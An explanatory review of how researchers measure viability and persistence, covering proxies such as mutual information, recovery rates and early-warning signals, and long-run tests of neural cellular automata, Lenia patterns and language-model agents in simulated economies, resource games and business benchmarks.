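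A mutation can break such a link in bacteria. Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, explains that some bacteria find food by sensing a food chemical directly, while others respond to how well their own metabolism is running. To tell which mechanism a bacterium uses, biologists study mutants that can't digest the chemical. If the mutants still swim towards it, they must be sensing it directly, since it no longer affects their metabolism. The concentration of the chemical was a good proxy for nourishment until the mutation made it useless. Bacteria that respond to their metabolism are better protected against such changes, and can respond appropriately to substances that none of their ancestors encountered.

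### Viability indicators

Egbert and Pérez-Mercader (2018), in *Methods for Measuring Viability and Evaluating Viability Indicators*, define a viability indicator as a measurable quantity that covaries with a system's viability and so can help to predict or influence that viability. Viability here means roughly how likely the system is to persist. Their methods are for dissipative structures, which need a steady supply of energy to exist. Egbert explains that these structures are suitable because they are always falling apart and have to keep rebuilding themselves, unlike a rock, which lasts until something destroys it. Rebuilding happens at a rate, so an observer can measure how well it keeps up with the decay.

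The right indicator depends on which system is supposed to persist. Egbert models an oil droplet in water with a chemical reaction on its surface. The reaction makes the surface flow, which pushes the droplet towards places where the reaction runs faster. The oil itself is passive. The self-preserving system consists of the reaction, the flow and the motion, which support one another. The droplet's size would be a poor indicator, because the oil could remain long after the reaction had stopped.

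Egbert and Pérez-Mercader use information theory to judge how good an indicator is. One such score is the mutual information between an indicator's current value and survival to a later date. Suppose that 50 of 100 robots repair damage quickly and 50 slowly, and that 45 of the quick ones and 5 of the slow ones survive the next 1,000 days. Without the indicator, the uncertainty about whether a robot will survive is 1 bit. Knowing its repair speed reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the indicator supplies 0.53 bits of information. Paint colour would supply 0 bits if half the robots of each colour survived.

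Such a score also depends on which systems are in the sample. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) studies a version of Daisyworld, a model planet whose daisies affect the temperature they need. Viability rises steeply at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information between the daisies and their environment, out of a possible 4.64. Above the second rise, viability levels off and further information makes no difference. Mutual information is therefore a good indicator of viability across all the simulations, but it is nearly useless for comparing those already on the plateau, which may be the ones a researcher most wants to compare.

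Other proxies are informative in only one direction. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy as a stand-in for the probability of being in the viability region, because researchers often know that such a region exists without being able to specify it. Suppose a system has 1,024 possible states, 16 of them living, and its entropy is 9 bits. Let p be the probability that it is alive. Whether it is alive accounts for at most 1 bit of the uncertainty. Beyond that, a living system has at most 4 bits of uncertainty and a dead one at most 10, so

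9 ≤ 1 + 4p + 10(1 − p)

and p is at most 1/3. High entropy is therefore bad news, but low entropy proves little, since a dead system can have it too.

If the desirable region is known, a researcher can estimate survivability, which *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) defines as the probability that a system started in a random state stays within that region during its transient. If 900 of 1,000 random starts stay inside, the estimate is 90 percent, give or take about two points. This margin is the same however many variables the system has, whereas a grid soon becomes too large to compute as variables are added. But the estimate depends on how the researcher picks the starting states and when the simulations stop. Random starts would also mostly miss the thin regions of doomed states that McShaffrey and Beer found by calculating backward,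 which is a serious problem if the system tends to end up near them.

### Recovery after a disturbance

A common measure of stability is the time a system takes to return to equilibrium after a disturbance. *Viability and Resilience of Languages in Competition* contrasts this with viability theory, in which the aim is to keep the system within a set of acceptable states, here those in which two languages coexist safely. If one language has died out and a few people take lessons in it, the community might quickly return to speaking only the other. Its recovery time is short, but its equilibrium is outside the acceptable set. McShaffrey and colleagues describe the same problem in cells. A cell whose attractor lies outside the viability region dies sooner if it approaches the attractor faster.

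Even when the equilibrium is healthy, the speed of return leaves out what happens on the way. Hogenkamp (2026), in *Regulatory capacity is not a scalar*, argues that we should keep the rate of recovery separate from its burden, meaning the accumulated cost of the deviations, and keep both separate from viability. A small example shows why. Let x and y be the deviations of two quantities from their healthy values, and let them change at these rates:

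dx/dt = −x + ky

dy/dt = −y

Both of the system's eigenvalues, which determine its long-run rate of return, are −1 for any k. Suppose a disturbance raises y to 1. If k = 0, y decays and x stays at zero. If k = 10, x follows 10te^(−t), which rises to 3.7 after one time unit and then falls. If the system dies when x exceeds 3, it survives with k = 0 and dies with k = 10, although the eigenvalues are identical.

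The burden, measured by adding up x² + y² over the whole recovery, also differs, at 0.5 for k = 0 and 25.5 for k = 10. But if the disturbance raises x instead of y, the total is 0.5 for both. A mirror-image system in which x drives y would be more sensitive to disturbances in x, so which of the two is more stable depends on whether the surroundings disturb x or y.

The choice of units also affects whether a system appears to overshoot. If we measure x in units ten times as large, the equations with k = 10 become those with k = 1, and x² + y² falls throughout the recovery, so the dangerous overshoot seems to disappear. Hogenkamp notes that every stable linear system has some measure of size by which all deviations shrink steadily, so a claim about overshoot means little until someone justifies the measure. A viability boundary can provide that justification. In the new units the lethal limit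 is 0.3 and x still reaches 0.37, so the system dies whichever units we choose.

A finite-time Lyapunov exponent measures how fast small differences between runs grow or shrink. If two runs start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are d_T apart after time T, the exponent is

(1/T) · ln(d_T/d₀)

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is positive if two runs have moved apart over a time T and negative if they have come together. The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is its limit as T goes to infinity. In the example with k = 10, two runs that differ slightly in y have an exponent of about +1.3 at T = 1 and −0.5 at T = 10, and the limit is −1. A researcher who reports a finite-time exponent therefore has to report T as well.

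A negative exponent at one horizon doesn't show that a system will last. In the equation dx/dt = μ + x², which has no equilibrium when μ is positive, nearby runs converge while x is negative. With μ at one millionth, x can stay negative for about 1,570 time units. A test during that period would give a negative exponent, as it would near a stable equilibrium, but x would still go to infinity later. A positive exponent doesn't prove danger either, because a chaotic system can stay in its viability region forever.

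### Early-warning signals

Recovery from small deviations often slows before an equilibrium vanishes, an effect called critical slowing down. In the same equation with μ negative, small deviations from the stable equilibrium decay at the rate 2√(−μ). As μ rises from −0.01 to −0.0001, the rate drops from 0.2 to 0.02, so recovery takes ten times as long.

Noise constantly disturbs most systems, so an observer can look for slower recovery without having to disturb the system. Suppose each deviation from equilibrium is φ times the previous one plus fresh noise with variance σ². Successive deviations then have correlation φ, and their variance is σ²/(1 − φ²). As recovery slows, φ gets closer to 1, so the correlation and the variance both rise. If φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples.

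The variance also quadruples if the noise becomes twice as strong, even though the system is as stable as before. The correlation stays the same in that case, so checking both helps. But the correlation would rise if the noise itself became more persistent, for example because warm and cold spells lasted longer.

Short records cause both false alarms and misses. Suppose an observer compares the correlation φ in two stretches of 100 observations each, and sets the threshold so that an unchanged system triggers a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If φ has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, the test detects the increase only about one time in five. With 1,000 observations in each stretch, it detects the increase about five times in six. Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely, and ten independent comparisons of an unchanged system have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one.

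The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common real shifts are. If one system in 100 is approaching a shift, and a test detects 80 percent of such systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, only about one alarm in seven is correct. To estimate the test's detection and false-alarm rates, researchers have to apply the same rule to systems that later shifted and to systems that did not. Researchers who study only famous collapses can estimate how often the test misses a shift, but not its false-alarm rate.

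More data would not help predict failures that involve no weakening equilibrium. The animal that dies after two failed feedings in a row recovers as quickly shortly before its death as at any other time. The robot living off its store of parts repairs itself promptly until it runs out of them. The supertransients whose averages stay constant until the chaos ends give no warning through those averages.

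### The idempotence defect

Tsiokos proposes a measure of whether a coarse description of a system stays the same while the details change. The measure comes from the simulated agent that moves around a ring and spends a budget on repairs. The agent's full state includes its position, its budget, a phase that alternates between two values, and whether it is damaged. The coarse description includes the first three but not the damage.

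The calculation takes one label at a time. It starts with all the full states that share the label, treats them as equally likely, and follows the agent's policy for τ steps. The most common label at the end becomes E(x), where x is the label at the start. If applying E twice gives the same result as applying it once, E is idempotent. The idempotence defect is the share of labels for which it does not, so that

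E(E(x)) ≠ E(x)

A label can change during the first τ steps without adding to the defect, as long as the new label then stays the same.

The horizon τ has to match the system's cycle. The phase is part of the label, and it switches after any odd number of steps. If τ is odd, E(x) is in the opposite phase from x, and E(E(x)) is back in the original phase. E(E(x)) and E(x) therefore differ for every label, and the defect is 1 however stable the agent is in other respects. Tsiokos uses τ = 2, the shortest horizon that covers a whole cycle. But a horizon that matches one cycle can hide another. An agent that moves one place per step around a ring of eight places has a defect of 1 at τ = 2 and 0 at τ = 8, although it never stops moving.

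At τ = 2, Tsiokos finds a defect of 1 with repair disabled and 0 with repair enabled, and concludes that maintenance makes the labels behave like stable objects. But the two agents also follow different policies. The agent without repair always moves right, while the other repairs itself whenever it is damaged and has the resources to do so, and otherwise moves right. Since position is part of the label, steady movement could produce a defect of 1 even without damage. A better control would be an agent that cannot repair itself but stands still whenever the other would have stopped for repairs.

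A later experiment in the same preprint switches features of the model on and off, again with τ = 2 and the same labels. The second column gives the size of the viability kernel:

| Version of the agent | Viable states | Idempotence defect |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 64 | 0.333 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 0 |
| Actions cost nothing | 64 | 1 |
| More noise | 64 | 0.333 |
| Moves do not depend on the phase | 64 | 0.333 |
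| Learning enabled | 128 | 0.333 |

Now the agent without repair has a perfect score, even though no state in the model guarantees its survival, and the full agent does worse. The labels and the horizon can't explain the reversal, because they are the same in both experiments. Tsiokos doesn't state which policy produced the defects in this table, so any explanation is partly a guess, but a plausible one is that the agent without repair runs out of budget. In this experiment a state counts as safe if the budget is at least one unit, whether or not the agent is damaged, so an empty kernel means that the budget can run out whatever the agent does. When the budget is too small for an action, the action has no effect. Once the budget runs out, the agent stands still, its label stops changing, and its defect is zero.

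On this reading, the agent without repair could still keep moving in the earlier experiment but soon could not in the later one. The version whose actions use up no resources also fits this reading, since it can always move and its defect is 1. The measure seems to respond largely to whether the agent is moving, and a dead agent stays in one place.

The rest of the table gives more reason for caution. Making repair less reliable lowers the defect from 0.333 to 0, which is the wrong direction for a measure of maintenance. The five versions with exactly 64 viable states have defects of 0, 0.333 or 1.

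Besides a low defect, Tsiokos requires an agent to have a nonempty viability kernel and positive empowerment. The version without repair has neither. Combining the measures is sensible, but the preprint sets no threshold for a "low" defect, so it is unclear whether the full agent's defect of 0.333 qualifies.

The defect also ignores less likely outcomes, because E keeps only the most common label. Suppose a system dies within τ steps in 40 percent of runs and otherwise keeps its label. Then E leaves the label unchanged and the defect is zero, yet after ten periods of τ steps only 0.6 percent of these systems would still be alive.

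### When has a learning agent settled?

A system that learns may keep changing its behaviour long after its body has stabilised. Researchers often take a flat learning curve as a sign that learning has finished. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) offers two accounts of what finishing could mean. It defines a bounded agent as one with finitely many internal states, which include its memory and everything it has learned. One rule updates the agent's state after each action and observation, and another chooses actions based on that state.

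By one definition, an agent's behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states needed to produce all its future behaviour can no longer decrease. Consider an agent that takes action A for 1,000 steps and action B from then on. At the start it needs 1,001 states, 1,000 of them to count down to the switch. After 900 steps it still needs 101, but someone who has watched only those steps cannot tell it apart from an agent that will take action A for ever. Its behaviour converges only after step 1,000, when a single state is enough. An agent that alternates between A and B for ever has converged from the start, with two states.

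The number of states needed to produce an agent's behaviour from a given time onward never rises as that time moves later, because whatever can produce all the behaviour from now on can also produce the part that remains later. This number is a whole number, so it must eventually stop falling, and every bounded agent's behaviour therefore converges at some time. In practice, finiteness alone doesn't usefully limit how long this takes. One kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and the number needed could in principle fall almost that many times.

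Their account of performance requires that the agent's performance changes only if its internal state changes, but this can fail because of something outside the agent. Suppose the robot with the store of parts follows one fixed routine and has no memory of how many parts are left, so its behaviour has converged. If we measure performance by expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, performance still declines as the store empties, even though the robot's internal state stays the same. Once the robot has broken down for good, its performance stops changing, so convergence on this measure doesn't show that the robot is healthy either.

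Both definitions refer to the whole future, so a flat learning curve is only a proxy for either. A researcher with access to an agent's program can look directly for countdowns and other hidden changes, but one who has only the record has to rely on how similar agents have behaved over longer periods.

### Checking a proxy against longer runs

A direct way to validate a proxy is to measure it at a short horizon T, keep the systems running much longer, and see whether it predicted which ones lasted. Pierce, Anderson and colleagues apply this idea to cells in *Experimental and computational approach to establish fit-for-purpose cell viability assays*. They injured Jurkat cells, a line of human immune cells, by heating them to about 45 °C, and measured viability immediately and 24 hours later. They wanted to find assays that predict changes in how the cells multiply, which matters to someone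 growing them for a product. NIST, the US standards institute, advises choosing indicators relevant to the intended use and accounting for properties of the sample, such as debris, that can distort the result.

Validating a proxy requires some systems that fail between the short horizon, when the proxy is measured, and the long horizon, when its predictions are checked. In the neural cellular automata of Jain and colleagues, all the deaths had occurred by generation 100, so a proxy measured then would have had no later failures to predict. A proxy measured at generation 5 could be tested, but it would have to be more accurate than always predicting survival, which is correct for 20 of the 24 configurations.

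Researchers should also test a proxy on systems they did not use to choose it, just as they should recheck a frame found by searching. Holding out a few runs of the same systems is a weak safeguard, because the proxy may reflect a peculiarity of those systems. Hogenkamp proposes holding out whole contexts and kinds of disturbance. If a single number captures a system's capacity to cope, it should rank the systems in the same order under disturbances not used to construct it. A single number would fail that test for the system with k = 10 and its mirror image.

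Engineers who want to use the proxy to improve a design need more than evidence that it predicts survival. The same problem arises in medicine with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for outcomes such as death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, around 1990, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of higher risk. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

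A robot could have the same problem. Suppose that among robots of one design, those that recover quickly from damage tend to last longer because their repair arms are in better condition. Engineers then modify the design to replace parts twice as often. The modified robots recover faster in a 100-day test, but a store of 10,000 parts now lasts 5,000 days instead of 10,000.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in 1989. Once we know the surrogate's value, also knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. For the robots, we compare modified and unmodified ones with the same recovery time. The modified ones run out of parts sooner, so recovery time fails the test. The modification affects lifetime through the store of parts, which recovery time does not measure.

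If a surrogate passes Prentice's test for one modification, that is only weak evidence that it will pass for another, which may work differently. Medical statisticians therefore also compare many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Engineers could do the same with many design changes, testing each over both a short and a long period. Each change counts as one data point, so testing a thousand robots with the same change makes that point more precise but does not replace testing other changes.

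Researchers have to be able to observe the whole of the longer period, so they often have to validate the proxy on small or fast systems. In the made-up row of coupled sites, for example, the chaos is easy to follow to its end at 50 sites but not at 500. Researchers could test how the proxy's accuracy changes across rows of 50, 60 and 70 sites, but to use it at 500 they would have to assume that the trend continues.

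## What have longer runs of artificial systems shown?

The most direct way to check the result of a short test is to run the same kind of system for longer and see whether the result holds. Researchers have done this with patterns that grow on a grid and, more recently, with AI agents in simulated worlds.

### Pictures that grow

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed rule of a cellular automaton with a small neural network. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and transparency, and the other twelve have no set meaning, so cells can use them as signals to their neighbours. Every cell runs the same network, which reads the numbers of that cell and its neighbours and calculates how to change the cell's own numbers. The grid has to grow from a single living cell into a picture, such as a lizard.

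In the first version of the training, a pattern grew for between 64 and 96 steps, and the program then compared it with the target picture and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Nothing the pattern did after that comparison affected the training. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* reports that when these patterns ran for longer, some exploded and some decayed, while others happened to be almost stable or even regrew missing parts.

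To make the pictures last, Mordvintsev and colleagues started later training runs from a pool of patterns that earlier runs had produced. In each round, the program draws a few patterns from the pool, replaces the worst with a fresh single cell, runs them all for the usual number of steps, adjusts the network and puts the results back. A pattern that already looks right must therefore still look right many steps later. To teach repair, the program also erases part of some patterns before running them.

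The pool exposes the network to old patterns without any long training runs. One such experiment in *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) uses a pool of 1,000 patterns and batches of eight. If one pattern in each batch is reset, a pattern goes through eight rounds on average, or about 640 steps if a round lasts 80. The method resembles checking an invariant set, since a network that always brought nearby states back to the target would keep the picture forever. But training only samples those states, so it doesn't prove that the picture will last.

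Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, compared 30 networks trained for growth alone, growth with persistence, or growth with repair. All 30 passed the same short test of picture quality, but by step 4,096 eight of the ten networks trained only to grow had lost the target picture, while all the others still had it. Anyone who knew how the networks had been trained would have had good reason to expect this difference, although the short test did not reveal it. Zuo and colleagues could distinguish the networks trained to persist from those trained to repair only by damaging the patterns.

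They also examined the common practice of letting each cell skip some updates at random. With the standard training for persistence, all ten networks trained with random skipping passed the short test, compared with three of ten trained without it. Those ten networks then kept their pictures for 4,096 steps with random skipping switched off, so they did not need it to persist after training.

When updates are random, a test based only on averages can also give the wrong result. Suppose each update multiplies a small error by −1.5, and a cell updates half the time. Averaged over many runs, the error shrinks by three quarters at every step, because positive and negative errors cancel. In any single run, though, the error at each step either stays the same size or grows by half. Zuo and colleagues derive an exact criterion for a simple grid, using the average squared error, and find four settings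 that a test of the average error alone misclassifies.

Newer work has found the same loss of stability where training omits the pool. *Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses an automaton to sharpen the outlines of land types, such as forest and water, in satellite maps. Training covers at most 64 steps. The best version improved a measure of outline accuracy by 2.36 percentage points at about steps 60 to 72, but the gain fell to 1.96 points at step 96 and 0.60 at step 128. The paper attributes the decline to the missing pool, because the states after step 64 are unlike any in the network's training. The run ended at step 128, but if the gain kept falling at the rate of the last 32 steps, it would disappear at about step 142.

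There may be other ways to get stability. In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025), a study of visual puzzles, varying the probability of skipped updates during training improved long-term stability without a pool. Neighbours are a further difficulty, because an organism that persists alone may not be stable near another. *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) describes a test in which two organisms start close together and grow for 1,000 steps before the experimenters compare them with an ideal picture of both. Adding a value to each cell to mark the organism's identity made the organisms more stable.

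### Obstacles in Lenia

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2018, is a version of the Game of Life with smoothly varying states and much larger neighbourhoods. Its patterns include soft-edged blobs that glide across the grid. Many are fragile, so a researcher has to disturb them before calling them self-maintaining.

Gautier Hamon, Mayalen Etcheverry and colleagues used an automated search to find Lenia rules that produce localised patterns able to travel, keep their form and get past obstacles that block growth. They then tested the patterns under conditions that the search had not included, such as changes of scale and random updates.

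Adding obstacles is more informative here than running longer. A pattern that has returned to its exact form on an empty grid will keep repeating, as the highway of Langton's ant does, so more steps reveal nothing new. A moving pattern on a cluttered grid keeps meeting new surroundings. If it survives 50 random layouts, up to about 6 percent of such layouts could still destroy it, by the rule of three. Requiring movement helps find patterns that face such challenges, but movement isn't necessary for self-maintenance, since a pattern could also rebuild itself in one place.

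### A town economy that was slow to mix

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents driven by a large language model into a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food and keep memories, and some own businesses. Each step simulates one hour. To measure how much the agents' wealth ranking changes, Regmi and colleagues calculate the correlation between ranks at the start and end, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if it is reshuffled at random. They also count how many agents move to a different fifth of the ranking.

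| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Agents who changed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% |

The ranking looks almost unchanged after two weeks, but it is changing slowly. Every 12-week run had a lower correlation than every two-week run, which would happen by chance only once in 715 times if run length made no difference. The two-week runs already hinted at this drop. If the correlation kept shrinking by the same factor every two weeks, it would fall from 0.964 at two weeks to 0.80 at 12 weeks, close to the measured 0.83.

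The same calculation gives 0.62 after 26 weeks, well below the measured 0.752. Mixing may slow down, or that run may be unusual. Inequality in the same run fell until about week 10 and then levelled off. One run isn't enough to tell whether the ranking will eventually mix completely.

Another experiment helps explain the slow mixing. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7 percent of the extra money 311 simulated hours later. Money that agents don't spend cannot change anyone else's rank. The speed of mixing also depends on the language model. Switching to a different model raised movement between fifths by 62 percent over two weeks, so a horizon that is long enough for one model may be too long or too short for another.

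### A resource game with a last round

GovSim is a game in which agents share a resource, such as fish in a lake. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, used a version with five agents who cannot communicate. The lake holds up to 100 units. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to that limit. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units. If the lake starts full, the agents can take a total of 50 units every round and it will refill each time.

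The standard game lasts 12 rounds. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of prompting the agents, running 50 games per method in each of three settings. In their own method, Theory of Scene, each agent works out a division of labour from information that all the agents share. With this method, the resource in the fishing setting lasted for an average of 99 percent of the rounds. It lasted for 84 percent under CFD, a method that rejects choices based on arbitrary conventions, and 81 percent under HypMinds, in which agents test guesses about one another's strategies.

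They then extended the game to 120 rounds. With CFD and HypMinds, the fish ran out before the end. With Theory of Scene, the lake stayed full until the final rounds, when the agents emptied it. Emptying it then made sense, because the agents knew when the game would end and any fish left over were worth nothing to them. Taking 50 units in each of the first 119 rounds and 100 in the last gives 6,050, which is 50 more than a group would get by preserving the lake to the end. A measure that records only whether the resource survived would count this better result as a failure.

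In the other two settings, Theory of Scene failed for a different reason. Half the runs had ended by round 12 when the resource was a pasture, and by round 28 when it was a river that factories pollute. In ordinary rounds the agents took almost exactly half the resource, which was the amount that would grow back. Then, in a single round, they divided all of it among themselves. The resource had not gradually declined beforehand.

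A constant risk per round fits these results well. If half the runs end by round 12, the risk is about 5.6 percent per round, and the average run should last about 70 percent of a 12-round game. The measured value in the standard games was 72 percent. For the river, a risk of 2.4 percent per round predicts 85 percent, and the measured value was 84.5 percent. The short games therefore gave a good estimate of the risk per round, but a run that survived 12 rounds was still unlikely to reach round 120. At these rates, about one river game in 20 and one pasture game in 1,000 would last that long. Yuan and colleagues do not separately state how many 120-round games they ran.

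### A year in an apartment

Agentopia is a simulated society that its developers ran with 100 agents for ten simulated years. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, Luo (2026) adapted it to a small language model on a single graphics card, with five agents sharing an apartment. Two of the three main runs reached the planned 52 weeks. The third stopped in week 51, when the model's input reached the system's limit of 24,576 tokens (fragments of text).

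No agent died in any of the runs, but this is weak evidence of stability. Luo's version gives each agent physical and mental health scores from 0 to 100, which another call to the language model adjusts every week. An agent can die only after its physical score has stayed below 10 for at least three weeks. That score started at 80 and never fell below it in any run, so the runs did not test how the agents would cope near the threshold for death. Luo also tried two runs without the health system, but technical faults stopped them at weeks 21 and 38.

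The agents' survival is also weak evidence that they keep doing anything new. In early tests, their written reflections began to repeat word for word after three to five weeks. Luo then varied the questions that prompted the reflections, and the repetition disappeared from later short tests. But in the year-long runs, 14 to 18 percent of the solitary-activity texts with no missing fields were still exact duplicates.

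It's unclear whether the third run should count as a failure of the agents or an interruption by the equipment. Luo's software keeps the text manageable by compressing old records into summaries of about 200 words, and later into entries of about 50 words. If this memory is part of the society being tested, the society grew until it could no longer function, whereas if it is part of the laboratory, the run was cut off at week 50. Either way, it would be unsafe to assume the cut-off was unrelated to the agents' behaviour, since their actions affect how much text accumulates.

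### A company that ends with no customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can run a simulated software company for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the run ends early if it goes bankrupt. Prices, advertising and research affect income only after a delay, while competitors improve and customers' preferences drift. Chen and colleagues tested 16 language models, with three runs each.

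Only three models ended their best run with more money than they started with. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best run with $11.3 million but went bankrupt at around day 190 in both of its other runs. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through one run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. A test that stopped at GPT-5.5's peak would have made it look far more successful.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the task to 50 days. None of the models they tested ended above its starting balance, even though long-term planning mattered less. A 50-day score would therefore not show that some models can make a profit over 500 days. It may also differ from the score 50 days into the longer test, because the agents were told to maximise cash over the shorter period and could plan for it.

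A profit after 500 days also does not show that the company could keep going. In two of the three profitable best runs, the company ran out of customers and finished on its savings. GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers around the middle of the run. Only Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week. Three other models avoided bankruptcy in all their runs but lost most of their money, and Kimi K2.6 had less than 5 percent of it left in its best run. To judge whether a company could survive beyond day 500, an observer would need to record its income and customers as well as its cash.

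### Longer tasks

A longer task is different from a longer run of the same task. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so a short task still counts as short even if an agent fails at a simple action 50 times. They collected over 3,100 attempts at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

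Wang and colleagues found that success stayed fairly stable as tasks grew longer, then fell steeply past a certain length, which differed between domains. If every step had the same independent chance of error, each added step would reduce success by the same proportion. One plausible reason for the steeper drop is that early mistakes make later steps harder. These results come from GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so newer models may fail at different lengths.

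Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. In some, the agent repeated or built on an earlier mistake. In others, it ignored an instruction that was still in its text, or lost information because the text had become too long. The model's labels agreed well with a human's on 40 sample attempts. These types help explain why a long run may fail, but the experiment does not show how long an agent could maintain something after finishing it.

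### Three causes of late failure

A late change may result from slow dynamics. Wealth ranks in the town were changing from the beginning, but too slowly to be obvious in a two-week run. The same is true of many transients in mathematics and ecology. Precise measurements of the early change can help predict the later change if the rate stays roughly the same.

Errors can also accumulate. In the map-sharpening automaton, each step starts from the result of the last, so small errors can move the grid further from the states the network learned to handle. For the agents sharing the pasture and the river, the risk of failure accumulated without gradual damage to the resource. They could manage it perfectly for 20 rounds and destroy it in the next.

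Finally, the test apparatus may fail or distort the result. Luo's text limit and technical faults are examples. In the town economy, about 97 percent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited the number of simultaneous conversations. An observer who saw only the failed invitations might conclude that the agents were losing interest in one another. Chen and colleagues found that changing the software through which a model acts greatly changed its performance, and that two existing programs did not manage the agent's text reliably enough for 500 days. They therefore clear the record of past actions every simulated week and keep a memory file the agent can edit.

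Experimenters could distinguish these causes by restarting copies from a state shortly before the failure. In one copy they would correct the accumulated errors, for example by restoring a damaged picture or removing false entries from an agent's memory. In another they would raise a limit of the apparatus, such as the amount of text the model can read. If neither change delays the failure, slow dynamics become a more likely cause, though a chance event is still possible. Experimenters would need several restarts of each kind to tell a real delay from luck.

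Such experiments are rare because long runs take a lot of computing time and money. A year in Luo's apartment took 33 to 40 hours of computing, and the best run of Claude Fable 5 in CEO-Bench cost $265. The longest town run is a single trial, however many agents and transactions it contains. Even if three independent runs all succeed, the failure probability could still be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The three CEO-Bench runs for each model share one random seed, so they do not test the model in three independently generated markets.

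Doing a task for a long time is also different from keeping oneself going. An AI agent still exists after its simulated company goes bankrupt, and the agents in GovSim would keep running without the fish. People supply the electricity, repair the computers and restart the programs. The neural cellular automata come closer to self-maintenance, because the cells' activity preserves or rebuilds the pattern on which their later activity depends. But the pattern does not help maintain the network or the computer that runs it.
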